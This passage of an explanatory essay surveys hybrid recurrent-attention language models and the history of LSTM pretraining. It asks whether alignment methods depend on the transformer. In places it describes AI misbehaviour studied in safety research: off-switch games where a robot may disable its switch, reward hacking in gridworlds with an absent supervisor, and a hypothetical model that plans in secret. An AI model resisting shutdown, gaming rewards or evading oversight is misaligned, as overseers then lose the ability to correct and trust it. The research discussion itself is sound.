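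W_t = W_{t−1} D_t + β_t (v_t − W_{t−1} D_t k_t) k_tᵀ

The new part is D_t, a diagonal matrix of numbers that shrink the memory's old content at each token. Gated DeltaNet uses a single number for the whole memory, while Kimi Delta Attention uses one for each entry of the key. If one entry has a factor of 0.99 and another 0.5, after ten tokens the first keeps about 90% of its old content and the second about 0.1%. A network with Kimi Delta Attention can therefore keep some kinds of information much longer than others.

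According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a single 128 × 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers, replaces the growing store of keys and values. An ordinary attention head with keys and values of 128 entries stores 256 numbers per token, so it needs more memory than the matrix after 64 tokens and about 16,000 times as much at a million. The 24 layers with full attention still have a store that grows with the text.

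This saving does not seem to have reduced quality much. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller hybrid with the same three-to-one ratio on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on both short and long texts than a full-attention model trained on the same amount. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially that hybrid scaled up from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion. However, K3 has no full-attention counterpart to compare it with. Moonshot estimates that K3 uses training compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but this figure covers all the changes together, including the training data.

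K3 is also close to the best closed models. According to Moonshot's model card, it scored 74.7 on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, compared with 73.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot acknowledges that K3 trails both models overall. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* adds that K3 was the first open model to beat every closed model on a blind coding benchmark.

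Moonshot removed attention from most of K3's layers but added a kind of attention between layers. Each layer can draw on the outputs of earlier layers, with weights that depend on their content. Raschka reports that this improves results slightly and adds about 4% to the cost of training. K3 also omits the 2017 transformer's position codes.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and no recurrent layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's report, explains that the computing resources ordinary attention needs limit how long a model can reason and how much material it can work through. The model alternates between two kinds of attention layer. The first merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, and each position attends to the 1,024 most relevant entries. The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. Both also attend to the last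 128 tokens individually. For a million tokens, the first kind selects from 250,000 merged entries and the second attends to about 7,800.

DeepSeek estimates that this takes about 2% of the memory of a common form of attention, the one in the 32-layer example above. With 61 layers, that form would need about 250 gigabytes for a million tokens, so 2% is about 5 gigabytes. But the design is complicated. To reduce risk, DeepSeek kept many components that had worked in preliminary tests, and it hopes to simplify the architecture later. The effect on quality is hard to isolate. The smaller V4-Flash has about a third as many parameters active per token as the previous model and scored higher on a long-document benchmark, 44.7 to 40.2, but its data and training had changed too.

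Alibaba's Qwen models had already combined three Gated DeltaNet layers with one attention layer. In August 2026, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next replaced that attention layer with a sparse one. GLM-5.3-Flash combines Kimi's recurrent layers with a version of DeepSeek's sparse attention, and K3.1 Pro made a similar change in November. In each of K3.1 Pro's 24 remaining attention layers, a small learned component selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token. Raschka points out that the unselected tokens remain available at the next step. The model therefore uses fewer earlier tokens at once but still has to store them all.

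Nvidia has also released hybrids of attention and recurrent layers. hfviewer, a site that catalogues model architectures, found linear attention in 29% of the models it added in one quarter of 2026, compared with almost none a year earlier. That figure counts models of every size and doesn't measure how many people use them, but it shows how fast an alternative can spread once a few prominent developers adopt it.

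### MiniMax's reversal

MiniMax made the boldest attempt to do without attention. According to Leiphone, Zhong Yiran, who had worked on linear attention since 2021, was looking in late 2023 for a company willing to try it at a large scale. He put the chance of success at close to 99%, and guessed that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, would have put it at about 50%. Yan agreed even though the project would take more than 80% of the company's research and development resources.

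MiniMax's early model with 15 billion parameters and only linear attention performed nearly as well as a transformer. Larger linear models had trouble finding specific details in long texts, so the team put back one layer of full attention after every seven linear layers. It ran about 3,700 pretraining experiments before committing to MiniMax-01, a model with 456 billion parameters and a context window of 4 million tokens. Zhong later described the hybrid design as a fallback.

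The next problem was multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to combine several facts or intermediate conclusions from different parts of a text. As MiniMax's models grew, the hybrids did worse than full attention on this, a weakness that the benchmarks used for MiniMax-01 had not revealed. The team designed new tests and changed the training, after which small hybrids matched full attention again. But it could not predict which weakness would appear next, and MiniMax-M2 went back to full attention in every layer.

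MiniMax also tried a hybrid with sliding-window attention, which covers only a fixed number of recent tokens. LMSYS (2025) reports that this failed despite further training on hundreds of billions of tokens or more. According to *Deep Dive into MiniMax-M2* (2026), the hybrid did significantly worse at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and agent tasks (long jobs a model does with tools) beyond 32,000 tokens. Recurrent layers can carry information from any distance, if imperfectly, so this result is not evidence against them.

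Some commentators took the reversal as proof that cheaper forms of attention don't work. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), by a developer of hybrid models, objected that MiniMax had not said this. In Sun, in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, the head of M2's pretraining wrote of efficient attention: "We are always working on it." MiniMax calculated that linear attention should become cheaper than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but listed three obstacles to getting that benefit in practice:

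- Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding, so its state needs more precise numbers.
- Servers save work by reusing stored results when many requests begin with the same text. This is straightforward with a separate record for each token, but a recurrent state summarises everything up to one point, so the server has to save it at the right places.
- A common way to speed up writing is to let a small model draft several tokens and have the large one check them together. If the large model rejects some of the draft, a recurrent network must return to an earlier state.

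MiniMax thought all three problems were solvable. They are the kind of disadvantage you would expect from lock-in, since developers had spent years working on the equivalent software for attention. The second matters a great deal commercially. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million input tokens when it can reuse stored results and $3.00 when it can't. Nine months after MiniMax described the problem, Moonshot announced that it had written the missing software for Kimi Delta Attention and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

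Better software for running the model wouldn't remove the weakness in multi-hop reasoning, but MiniMax's experience doesn't show that the weakness is permanent. Its linear layers used Lightning Attention, a simpler method without DeltaNet's rule for correcting old entries, and its small hybrids did catch up after changes in training.

MiniMax gave up full attention again in June 2026, this time for sparse attention. By then, its models were working as agents over many rounds, with search results, code and error messages accumulating in the text, and attending to all of it at every step took too much computation. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that, in a model with 109 billion parameters, the method needed 28.4 times less attention computation per token at a million tokens. It matched full attention on most benchmarks but was somewhat worse at retrieval from long texts. The paper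 also predicts that other developers will be able to adopt the method with little modification, because it adds a selection step to the kind of attention that most open models already use. Switching to recurrent layers requires many more changes, which gives sparse attention an advantage unrelated to its performance.

### Converting a trained transformer

A developer who wants to stop using attention may not have to train a new model from random weights. They can instead use distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. *Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distilled Pythia-1B, a transformer with about a billion parameters, into a Mamba model with no attention.

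Earlier attempts to convert a transformer directly had lost much of its ability, and researchers had often kept some attention layers to compensate. Moudgil and colleagues first trained a version of the transformer with linear attention, then used it as the starting point for a Mamba model. The converted model reached a perplexity of 14.01, against 13.86 for the original. The difference in loss is about 0.011, so the converted model typically gave the correct token about 1% less probability. It did worse on some tasks that depend on recalling details from the prompt, the same weakness that did not show up in average loss for other recurrent networks.

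In *Multi-Mixer Models*, Li, Trockman and colleagues (2026) built a model called Oryx that can switch between attention and recurrence in the middle of a text. The two modes share at least 90% of their weights, including those that produce keys and values. At each token, every layer updates both a recurrent state and a store of keys and values, so either mode can continue where the other stopped. During training, Li and colleagues divided each text into chunks and randomly assigned each chunk to a mode, with about three recurrent chunks for every attention chunk.

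At 1.4 billion parameters, each of Oryx's two modes, attention and recurrence, did slightly better on ordinary language tasks than a separate model that used only that mode. On retrieval tasks, Oryx performed nearly as well as a transformer even when it processed fewer than 10% of the tokens with attention. This mixture beat purely recurrent models by at least 38.6 percentage points on tests that hide a fact in a long text. The two mechanisms can evidently work from much the same internal information, though not entirely, since performance fell when Li and colleagues made the modes share their queries as well. Oryx also still needs the memory that attention requires, because it stores keys and values for every token even in recurrent mode.

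Google's DiffusionGemma is a different kind of conversion, but it is still a transformer, so we can't learn from it whether a model can work without attention.

Transferring what a trained transformer has learned into a recurrent network weakens lock-in. In Arthur's model, every earlier adoption of a technology puts its rival at a greater disadvantage. Conversion lets some of the investment in transformers benefit the rival instead. Moudgil and colleagues cite the large supply of trained transformers, and the accumulated knowledge of how to train them, as a reason to do this. But the model they converted is tiny by current standards, and nobody could have used the method in a world without a transformer to imitate.

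### Partly replaceable, or impossible to drop

The hybrids are evidence against the idea that investment keeps attention in place everywhere. Moonshot replaced attention in about three quarters of the layers of the largest open model of its time, and the model still came close to the best closed models. Attention layers in earlier transformers must have been doing a lot that recurrent layers can do more efficiently. Developers wrote the new software this required within a year or two.

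Yet none of the large models in the table drops attention entirely, even though doing so would save memory and money. MiniMax is the most informative case because it planned to use linear attention alone, put most of its research budget behind the plan, and had a project leader who was almost certain it would work. It added full attention back because it had measured a defect. Developers who moved from full to sparse attention have also kept a store that grows with the text, even if DeepSeek compresses it and each token attends to only 2,048 earlier positions instead of a million. This fits the proofs and experiments on recall.

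The agreement among developers is weaker evidence than it looks, because they copy one another. GLM-5.3-Flash took its two main components from Kimi and DeepSeek, and three-to-one may have become the usual ratio partly because it worked for others. A company about to spend heavily on one training run also has good reason to keep a few attention layers as insurance, whether or not the model needs them. Without a full-size comparison between a hybrid and a purely recurrent model, it is hard to tell whether those layers are necessary.

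Still, a real need for attention explains MiniMax's retrieval problem better than neglect of the alternatives does. The lasting part of the transformer seems to be its ability to look up earlier parts of a text, while using attention for everything else was a much more contingent choice. A recurrent network with some attention added is also roughly what translation researchers were using in 2016.

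### A wager on 1 January 2027

The AI researcher Jonathan Frankle has a public bet against Sasha Rush, another AI researcher, that a "Transformer-like" model will hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. They had made the bet by October 2022, when Potts (2022) listed it in the notes to *Podcast episode*, an interview with Rush. Rush has since helped to develop alternatives. He wrote *The Mamba in the Llama*, a paper on distilling hybrid models, with Tri Dao, one of Mamba's inventors, and others (cited in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, 2026).

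Forecasters on Metaculus favour Frankle's side. On a question opened in 2024, they gave a 98% chance that transformers would lead on most language benchmarks on the same date, though only 19 people took part.

In 2022 the phrase "Transformer-like" probably seemed clear enough, because the main alternatives had no attention. Whether a hybrid is Transformer-like depends on the definition. K3 qualifies if the definition requires only some full attention, or only the transformer's arrangement of alternating layers, but not if most of the layers that move information between positions must use attention. K3.1 Pro has no full attention, but neither does DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose developers say it retains the transformer architecture.

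The leading model on 1 January will probably be closed, so the judges may not know how many of its layers use attention. If Frankle wins, the model could therefore be anything from a conventional transformer to one whose layers are mostly recurrent.

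## The main views on alignment, and whether language models needed the transformer

A leading model with mostly recurrent layers would still have learned from human writing, and people would still give it instructions in words. Alignment researchers disagree about how much their work depends on those facts and how much on the architecture. Some expect most of their methods to work on almost any AI system. Others think the transformer made AI unusually easy to oversee. A third group thinks alignment depends mainly on whether the AI is a language model. If they are right, alignment would have been much the same without the transformer, as long as language models had still been developed.

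### Methods that never look inside

Many alignment methods don't require attention, or even a language model. Tests for deception need only a system that accepts inputs and produces outputs. The same is true of automated auditing, in which one AI system questions another and looks for bad behaviour. Other experiments need a system that developers can train. Researchers might give a model a hidden goal and see whether a second team can discover it, or train a model on tasks where cheating earns a high score and see whether it then misbehaves elsewhere.

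Interpretability is a harder case because its tools depend on what is inside the network, but a tool for transformers may have a close equivalent for other kinds of network. ROME, for example, changes a single fact in a trained transformer using two more general techniques: tracing which internal activity causes an answer, and making a small change to a weight matrix. Researchers could try either technique on another kind of network.

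Even if none of these methods carried over to later systems, people could use aligned language models to study and supervise those systems. The blog post *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) lists this as a reason for optimism, though it is fairly sceptical overall. It points out that overseers can't check written reasoning if a system doesn't use natural language, and that current interpretability techniques may not apply to other architectures.

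A test may also run on a new system but no longer measure the same thing. A questionnaire that reliably detects flattery in language models might not predict the behaviour of an agent that never learned from human writing. Some researchers hope that AI systems trained on the same world will represent it in similar ways, but this is still a hypothesis.

Doubt about whether alignment research will carry over is much smaller for recurrent language models. People who raise it often have in mind something like an AI that learns to pursue goals before it learns much about the world. Replacing attention with Mamba layers, while keeping the same training text and objective, is a far smaller change.

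### Reasoning in the open

The main argument that the transformer helped overseers is that its fixed number of layers forces it to write out long chains of reasoning as text, which people can read. Another design might do the same reasoning in its internal state.

Commenters on Thane Ruthenis's 2023 essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* debated how long this advantage would last. One gave about a 15% chance that AI will be able to automate research and development while still unable to plan anything complicated without writing it down. Another thought the chance was much higher, because developers will keep choosing networks that train in parallel, and such networks can do only limited reasoning between one token and the next. This commenter said the argument also applies to state-space models such as Mamba. If so, the advantage comes from parallel training,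 and many of the transformer's rivals would have kept it, though an LSTM might not have.

### Language models and other AI

Ruthenis argued that evidence from language models reveals little about the AI that alignment researchers originally feared, which could model the world and pursue goals as humans can, but with more processing power and different values. He compared studying language models for this purpose to studying gorilla neurology to win debates about moral philosophy against humans.

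In his view, developers could make language models a thousand times larger without creating a system that would try to take over, as long as they kept the same training setup. But he thought such models would never make great scientific discoveries, because the properties that made them safe also limited their abilities. He imagined a researcher who correctly concludes that language models are safe, then makes a small change to the architecture to overcome a limitation. The researcher still considers the result a language model, although it can now plan in secret.

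Language models have become far more capable since 2023 than this forecast allowed. Developers also now train them with much more trial and error, so a defender of Ruthenis could say that the setup he called safe is no longer in use. One commenter objected that careful experiments on current models, such as training them to misbehave, could produce relevant evidence even if chatbots' ordinary behaviour could not. Ruthenis conceded that his title might be too strong but stood by his main point that the limits of today's models may not apply to later AI.

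Ruthenis's scenario depends on a change of architecture, so he wouldn't call architecture irrelevant. But he would presumably put a language model made of Mamba layers in the same category as a transformer, and an agent that learned to plan without any text in another. Human writing matters because a model pretrained on it has seen many descriptions of what people want and forbid. This may not be enough to make the model safe, but an AI trained only in games would start without that knowledge and without a language for receiving instructions.

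Someone who takes this view therefore needs to know whether researchers would have pretrained large networks on text without the transformer.

### Text pretraining before the transformer

Google researchers were pretraining LSTMs on text by 2015. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) trained an LSTM on unlabelled text and then used its weights as the starting point for a classifier. An LSTM without pretraining had an error rate of 13.50% when classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Pretraining on next-word prediction reduced this to 7.64% according to the paper's table, or 8.98% according to its text. Pretraining the network to read a passage and reproduce it reduced the error rate to 7.24%, beating the previous record of 7.42%.

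Adding more text also helped. On a smaller set of Rotten Tomatoes reviews, pretraining on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews lowered the error from 20.3% to 16.7%. Dai and Le emphasised that unlabelled text is much cheaper than labelled examples.

Next-word prediction wasn't yet the obvious choice of objective. On Rotten Tomatoes without the extra text, pretraining with it did slightly worse than no pretraining. Dai and Le suspected that it taught the network to look only a few words ahead. A year later, *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016), also from Google, nevertheless used it to pretrain both halves of a recurrent network of the kind used in translation.

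Other researchers were making recurrent language models larger. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) introduced a large collection of news sentences and what its authors believed was the largest recurrent language model to date. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, February 2016) used LSTMs to lower the best perplexity for a single model on this collection from 51.3 to 30.0.

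In January 2017, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made recurrent models far larger. Between two LSTM layers they placed a "mixture of experts", a set of up to thousands of small networks, only a few of which process any given word. This lets the number of parameters grow much faster than the amount of computation. After ten passes through the news sentences, the results were:

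| Model | Parameters | Operations per word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier LSTM | 151 million | 151 million | 34.7 |
| Mixture of experts, low budget | 4.30 billion | 8.9 million | 34.1 |
| Mixture of experts, medium budget | 4.31 billion | 33.8 million | 31.3 |
| Mixture of experts, high budget | 4.37 billion | 142.7 million | 28.0 |

The low-computation model beat the earlier LSTM while using 6% as much computation. The largest mixture in the paper had 137 billion parameters, not far short of GPT-3's 175 billion, though it used only a small fraction of them for each word. Shazeer and colleagues aimed to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, and wrote that adding more hardware should make this possible.

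This is strong evidence that the ambition to build enormous text-trained models didn't depend on the transformer, which Shazeer helped to invent five months later. But recurrence was already limiting these models. The experts ran efficiently because the network could apply them to every position at once after an LSTM layer had finished. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that experts inside the LSTM itself would work even better, but the network would then have had to run them one position at a time.

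In April 2017, OpenAI made the case for next-token prediction more directly. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a one-layer variant of the LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews, which took about a month on four GPUs. A simple classifier given the network's internal state scored 91.8% on a standard test of sentiment, compared with 90.2% for a combination of 30 earlier models. One unit in the network tracked sentiment almost by itself.

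The model did less well on other kinds of text. On Yelp reviews of businesses, giving the classifier ten thousand times as many labelled examples improved its accuracy by little more than one percentage point. Radford and colleagues called this a "capacity ceiling" and blamed it partly on the narrow range of the training text. They suggested a larger network, a better architecture and a wider mix of text. They also concluded, two months before the transformer paper, that plain next-token prediction was enough to learn high-quality representations, and encouraged more research on it.

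### A forecast from recurrent networks

A company deciding whether to spend heavily on language models would want to know what more text would buy. In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, published measurements that could help with this. The team, at the Chinese company Baidu, spent about 50 years' worth of GPU time training networks on datasets of different sizes. For models that predict words, the loss ε fell with the amount of training text m according to

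ε(m) = α × m^(−0.0656)

Training on ten times as much text multiplied the loss by 10^(−0.0656), a reduction of about 14%. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks had almost the same exponent for loss, although their internal structures are quite different. The best network size grew roughly as the amount of text to the power 0.69, so ten times the text required about five times as many parameters.

Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better architecture lowers the loss curve but doesn't make it steeper. For language modelling, though, they had compared only recurrent networks, and Gundlach and colleagues later found that loss fell faster with compute for transformers than for LSTMs. Hestness's team also warned that language models would need far more data for large improvements, and found that bigger networks were harder to train. With more tuning, the bigger networks again came close to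 the predicted line. This is some evidence against Gwern's claim that larger LSTMs gained little, but the largest training set contained only about 330 million words.

The LSTM results on news sentences also share a weakness. The sentences in the One Billion Word collection are shuffled, so a network gains nothing from remembering anything before the current sentence. Jozefowicz, Shazeer and Hestness therefore all tested LSTMs on short texts, where Kaplan and colleagues found them strongest.

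### LSTMs and the first GPT

Two successful pretrained LSTMs came out in early 2018. The transformer was already available, but neither used it.

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, pretrained a three-layer LSTM without attention on 103 million words of Wikipedia, trained it further on text from the target task, and finally added a classifier. Earlier attempts had often failed because the network forgot what it had learned, so they changed the lower layers more slowly than the upper ones and brought layers into the last stage of training one at a time. On most of their six tasks, they reduced the error by 18% to 24%. On the IMDB reviews, the error fell to 4.6%, from 5.9% for the best earlier systems in their comparison. With only 100 labelled reviews, plus 50,000 unlabelled ones, the method did as well as training from scratch on 100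 times as many labelled examples. Howard and Ruder argued that the idea of pretraining was already there, but a lack of know-how had held it back.

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced the other system, ELMo, in *Deep contextualized word representations*. They trained LSTMs to predict text forwards and backwards on about 30 million sentences, then supplied the LSTMs' internal vectors as extra input to existing models. This set new records on six tasks. On a test of answering questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8.

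OpenAI's first GPT followed in June. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, pretrained a 12-layer transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books and then trained it further on each task. They named the work of Dai and Le and of Howard and Ruder as the closest to their own. They also put an LSTM through the same procedure, and trained the transformer on the tasks without pretraining:

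| Task | Pretrained transformer | Pretrained LSTM | Transformer, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 45.4 | 30.3 | 18.9 |
| Sentiment | 91.3 | 90.5 | 84.0 |
| Paraphrases in news | 82.3 | 83.2 | 79.4 |
| Similarity of sentences | 82.0 | 71.8 | 30.9 |
| Duplicate questions | 70.3 | 68.1 | 65.5 |
| Inference, varied sources | 81.8 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| Inference, Wikipedia | 88.1 | 81.1 | 71.2 |
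| Inference, small dataset | 56.0 | 54.6 | 53.8 |
| Average | 74.7 | 69.1 | 59.9 |

Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average score by 5.6 points, while leaving out pretraining lowered it by 14.8. On seven of the eight tasks, the pretrained LSTM beat the transformer that had not been pretrained. At this scale, pretraining mattered more than the architecture.

The LSTM had only one layer, so a better one might have come closer to the transformer, though the gap would probably have widened as both models grew. Radford and colleagues also tested the models without task-specific training, by comparing the probabilities they gave to possible answers, and the LSTM's performance was more erratic. That could have been important later, because people now expect language models to follow instructions for tasks they weren't specifically trained on. The LSTM systems of 2015 to 2018 mostly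 needed a separate classifier or other task-specific model for each job, so they offer little evidence that a large LSTM would have learned to follow such instructions.

Two months after GPT, *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) compared LSTM and transformer language models side by side, and described OpenAI's work as concurrent. Pretraining on text was well established by then, and the transformer was a better network for it. Researchers had already built pretrained language models without the transformer, which is good evidence that they would have done so if it had never been invented. Whether anybody would have paid to make one as large as GPT-3 is conjecture.

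### Alignment before language models

If nobody had paid for it, alignment research might have continued as it was in 2016 and 2017, when most of it was about agents that act in the world. These agents usually learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out much of this agenda. They discussed accidents in which a system does harm that its designers did not intend, and for concreteness they concentrated on reinforcement learning agents and systems that learn from labelled examples. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

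- Side effects: the robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: if it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, without asking everyone in the office each time.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
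- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

Much of the difficulty was in turning common sense into a formula. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise the robot for any difference between the room's present and original states. But the robot would then also try to stop other people from changing the room. Comparing the room with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing is better, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box. Another proposal was to penalise the robot's influence, measured by how much information its actions could convey to its surroundings. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit by that measure, so the penalty would be small even though the effect is large.

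A language model has learned a good deal about vases and power cuts from human writing, so its developers don't have to specify all of this by hand. They still have to make sure the model acts on what it has learned.

Another approach was to have the machine learn the goal from a person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. In one example, each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

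Suppose θ is 0.52. A human working alone would make two paperclips. A robot with no prior opinion would conclude that θ is between 0.5 and 1, and would make 90 paperclips. The total value is 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51. The human does better by teaching than by working efficiently, so a robot that assumes it is watching efficient work can draw the wrong conclusion.

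The same group applied this kind of uncertainty to shutting a machine down in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off or let a human decide. Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting a well-informed human decide is worth 7 on average, because the human will stop the plan if it is harmful. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by letting the human decide, and it has a reason to disable the switch if the human sometimes makes mistakes.

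The result depends on what the human can see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that the AI may have a reason to disable the switch, even when the human is perfectly rational, if each of them observes only part of the situation.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small grid environments to test agents of this kind for problems such as side effects, reward gaming and resistance to interruption. Each environment has a score for safe behaviour that the agent never sees. Two leading reinforcement learning agents of the time failed to solve the environments satisfactorily.

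These environments are still in use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies them to agents built on language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of them, and gives its agents written descriptions that never mention safety. In one environment, the agent loses 30 points for crossing a certain tile if a supervisor is present. When the supervisor is away, this shortcut earns a visible reward of 47 but a hidden score of only 17. The safe route earns 41 on both. Researchers can reuse these tests nine years later on systems that learned in an entirely different way, which supports the idea that behavioural methods would still work after a mere change from attention to recurrence.

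### Two alternative histories

The record before 2018 suggests two main ways in which AI could have developed without the transformer:

| | Recurrent language models | Game-trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of learning | human writing | rewards in games and simulations |
| How people would set a task | by describing it, or with examples and ratings | through a reward that they write or that the system learns |
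| Evidence that it could have happened | pretrained LSTMs, 2015–2018 | progress in Go and video games by 2016 |
| Main unknown | whether anyone would have paid for scale | whether skill in games would have become general ability |

If language models had been recurrent networks instead of transformers, alignment researchers would have faced much the same problems as they do now, probably a few years later. The models would still have been trained on text about human values and could have followed instructions in words. Researchers could have trained them on people's preferences, a method they were already trying on game-playing agents in 2017. They would have had no attention heads to use in interpretability work, and might have found a model's reasoning harder to follow. The models would also have been worse at recalling details from long texts, unless developers had added attention back.

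Game-trained agents would have changed alignment far more, because they would not have learned to use words. The agenda of 2016 would have remained central, with side effects and off switches as everyday engineering problems. Amodei and colleagues saw the growing promise of reinforcement learning as one reason to study accidents, so researchers took this direction seriously at the time. But for this to happen, a company would have had to abandon language models despite the successes of LSTMs and the steady improvement that Hestness and colleagues measured. The second history is therefore less likely than the first, though nobody can reliably estimate the probability of either.

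The histories might also have merged. Text was cheap and plentiful, and Dai and Le had shown that a recurrent network could learn from text first and then perform another task, so the developers of game-trained agents would have had good reason to try the same. In reality, developers started with text and added reinforcement learning later, which is why reward hacking and several of the other problems described in 2016 now apply to language models.

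## Training methods on other architectures

Training on human preferences is now one of the main ways to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant, but researchers developed it on game-playing agents and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted agents to learn goals that people can recognise but can't easily write as a formula, such as a backflip. Three processes ran at the same time:

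1. The agent acted, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict rewards that would explain the person's choices.

The reward model turns its predictions into a probability that the person prefers the first clip:

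P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is 73%. If the person chooses the second clip, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂.

With 700 human comparisons, the agents did nearly as well on eight robot tasks as agents trained on the true score. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, with 5,500 comparisons. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level. A simulated robot learned the backflip from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

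None of this involved a transformer. The reward model for the robots had two layers of 64 units, and the one for Atari was a small convolutional network. Agents were already exploiting flaws in learned rewards before anyone applied the method to large language models. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

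### What each method needs from a language model

The version for language models usually has three stages, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). Developers first train the model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a reward model learns from their choices by the same formula. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward of the model's answers, with a penalty if the model drifts too far from how it behaved at the start of this stage.

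Supervised fine-tuning works on every architecture discussed so far, because it needs only example answers and a way to calculate how each weight should change. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaces human labels about harm with the judgments of an AI system, which evaluates answers by a short list of written principles. The ability to understand those principles comes mainly from pretraining on text, so a capable recurrent model could judge answers too.

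Reinforcement learning also requires the probability of the model's own answer, because the usual update multiplies the answer's reward by the gradient of its log-probability (the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely). This probability is very hard to calculate for a diffusion model.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, has the same requirement in a simpler form. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers could train a model on preferences without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref for the same probability under a frozen copy from before preference training. Reinforcement learning tries to maximise

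average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward, KL measures how far the model has drifted from the frozen copy, and β sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the equation can be rearranged to give the reward:

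r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The preference formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. If people preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the better answer from −42 to −40 and lowered that of the worse one from −44 to −45. The expression inside σ is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the loss is 0.55. At the start of training, when the two copies are identical, it is 0.69.

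All four probabilities are for whole answers. An autoregressive model computes the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, as in pretraining. This works equally well for an LSTM, a Mamba model, a hybrid or a transformer, since attention doesn't appear in the loss.

### Diffusion models and the missing probability

A diffusion model can fill in the tokens of an answer in many orders. Ten tokens allow about 3.6 million, even if the model reveals them one at a time. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that the exact probability of the answer is the sum over all the paths that lead to it. Nobody can calculate that sum for an answer of ordinary length. LLaDA, the model Nie and colleagues built, has this problem even though it is a transformer. DPO, which uses this probability, therefore depends on token-by-token generation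 and not on attention.

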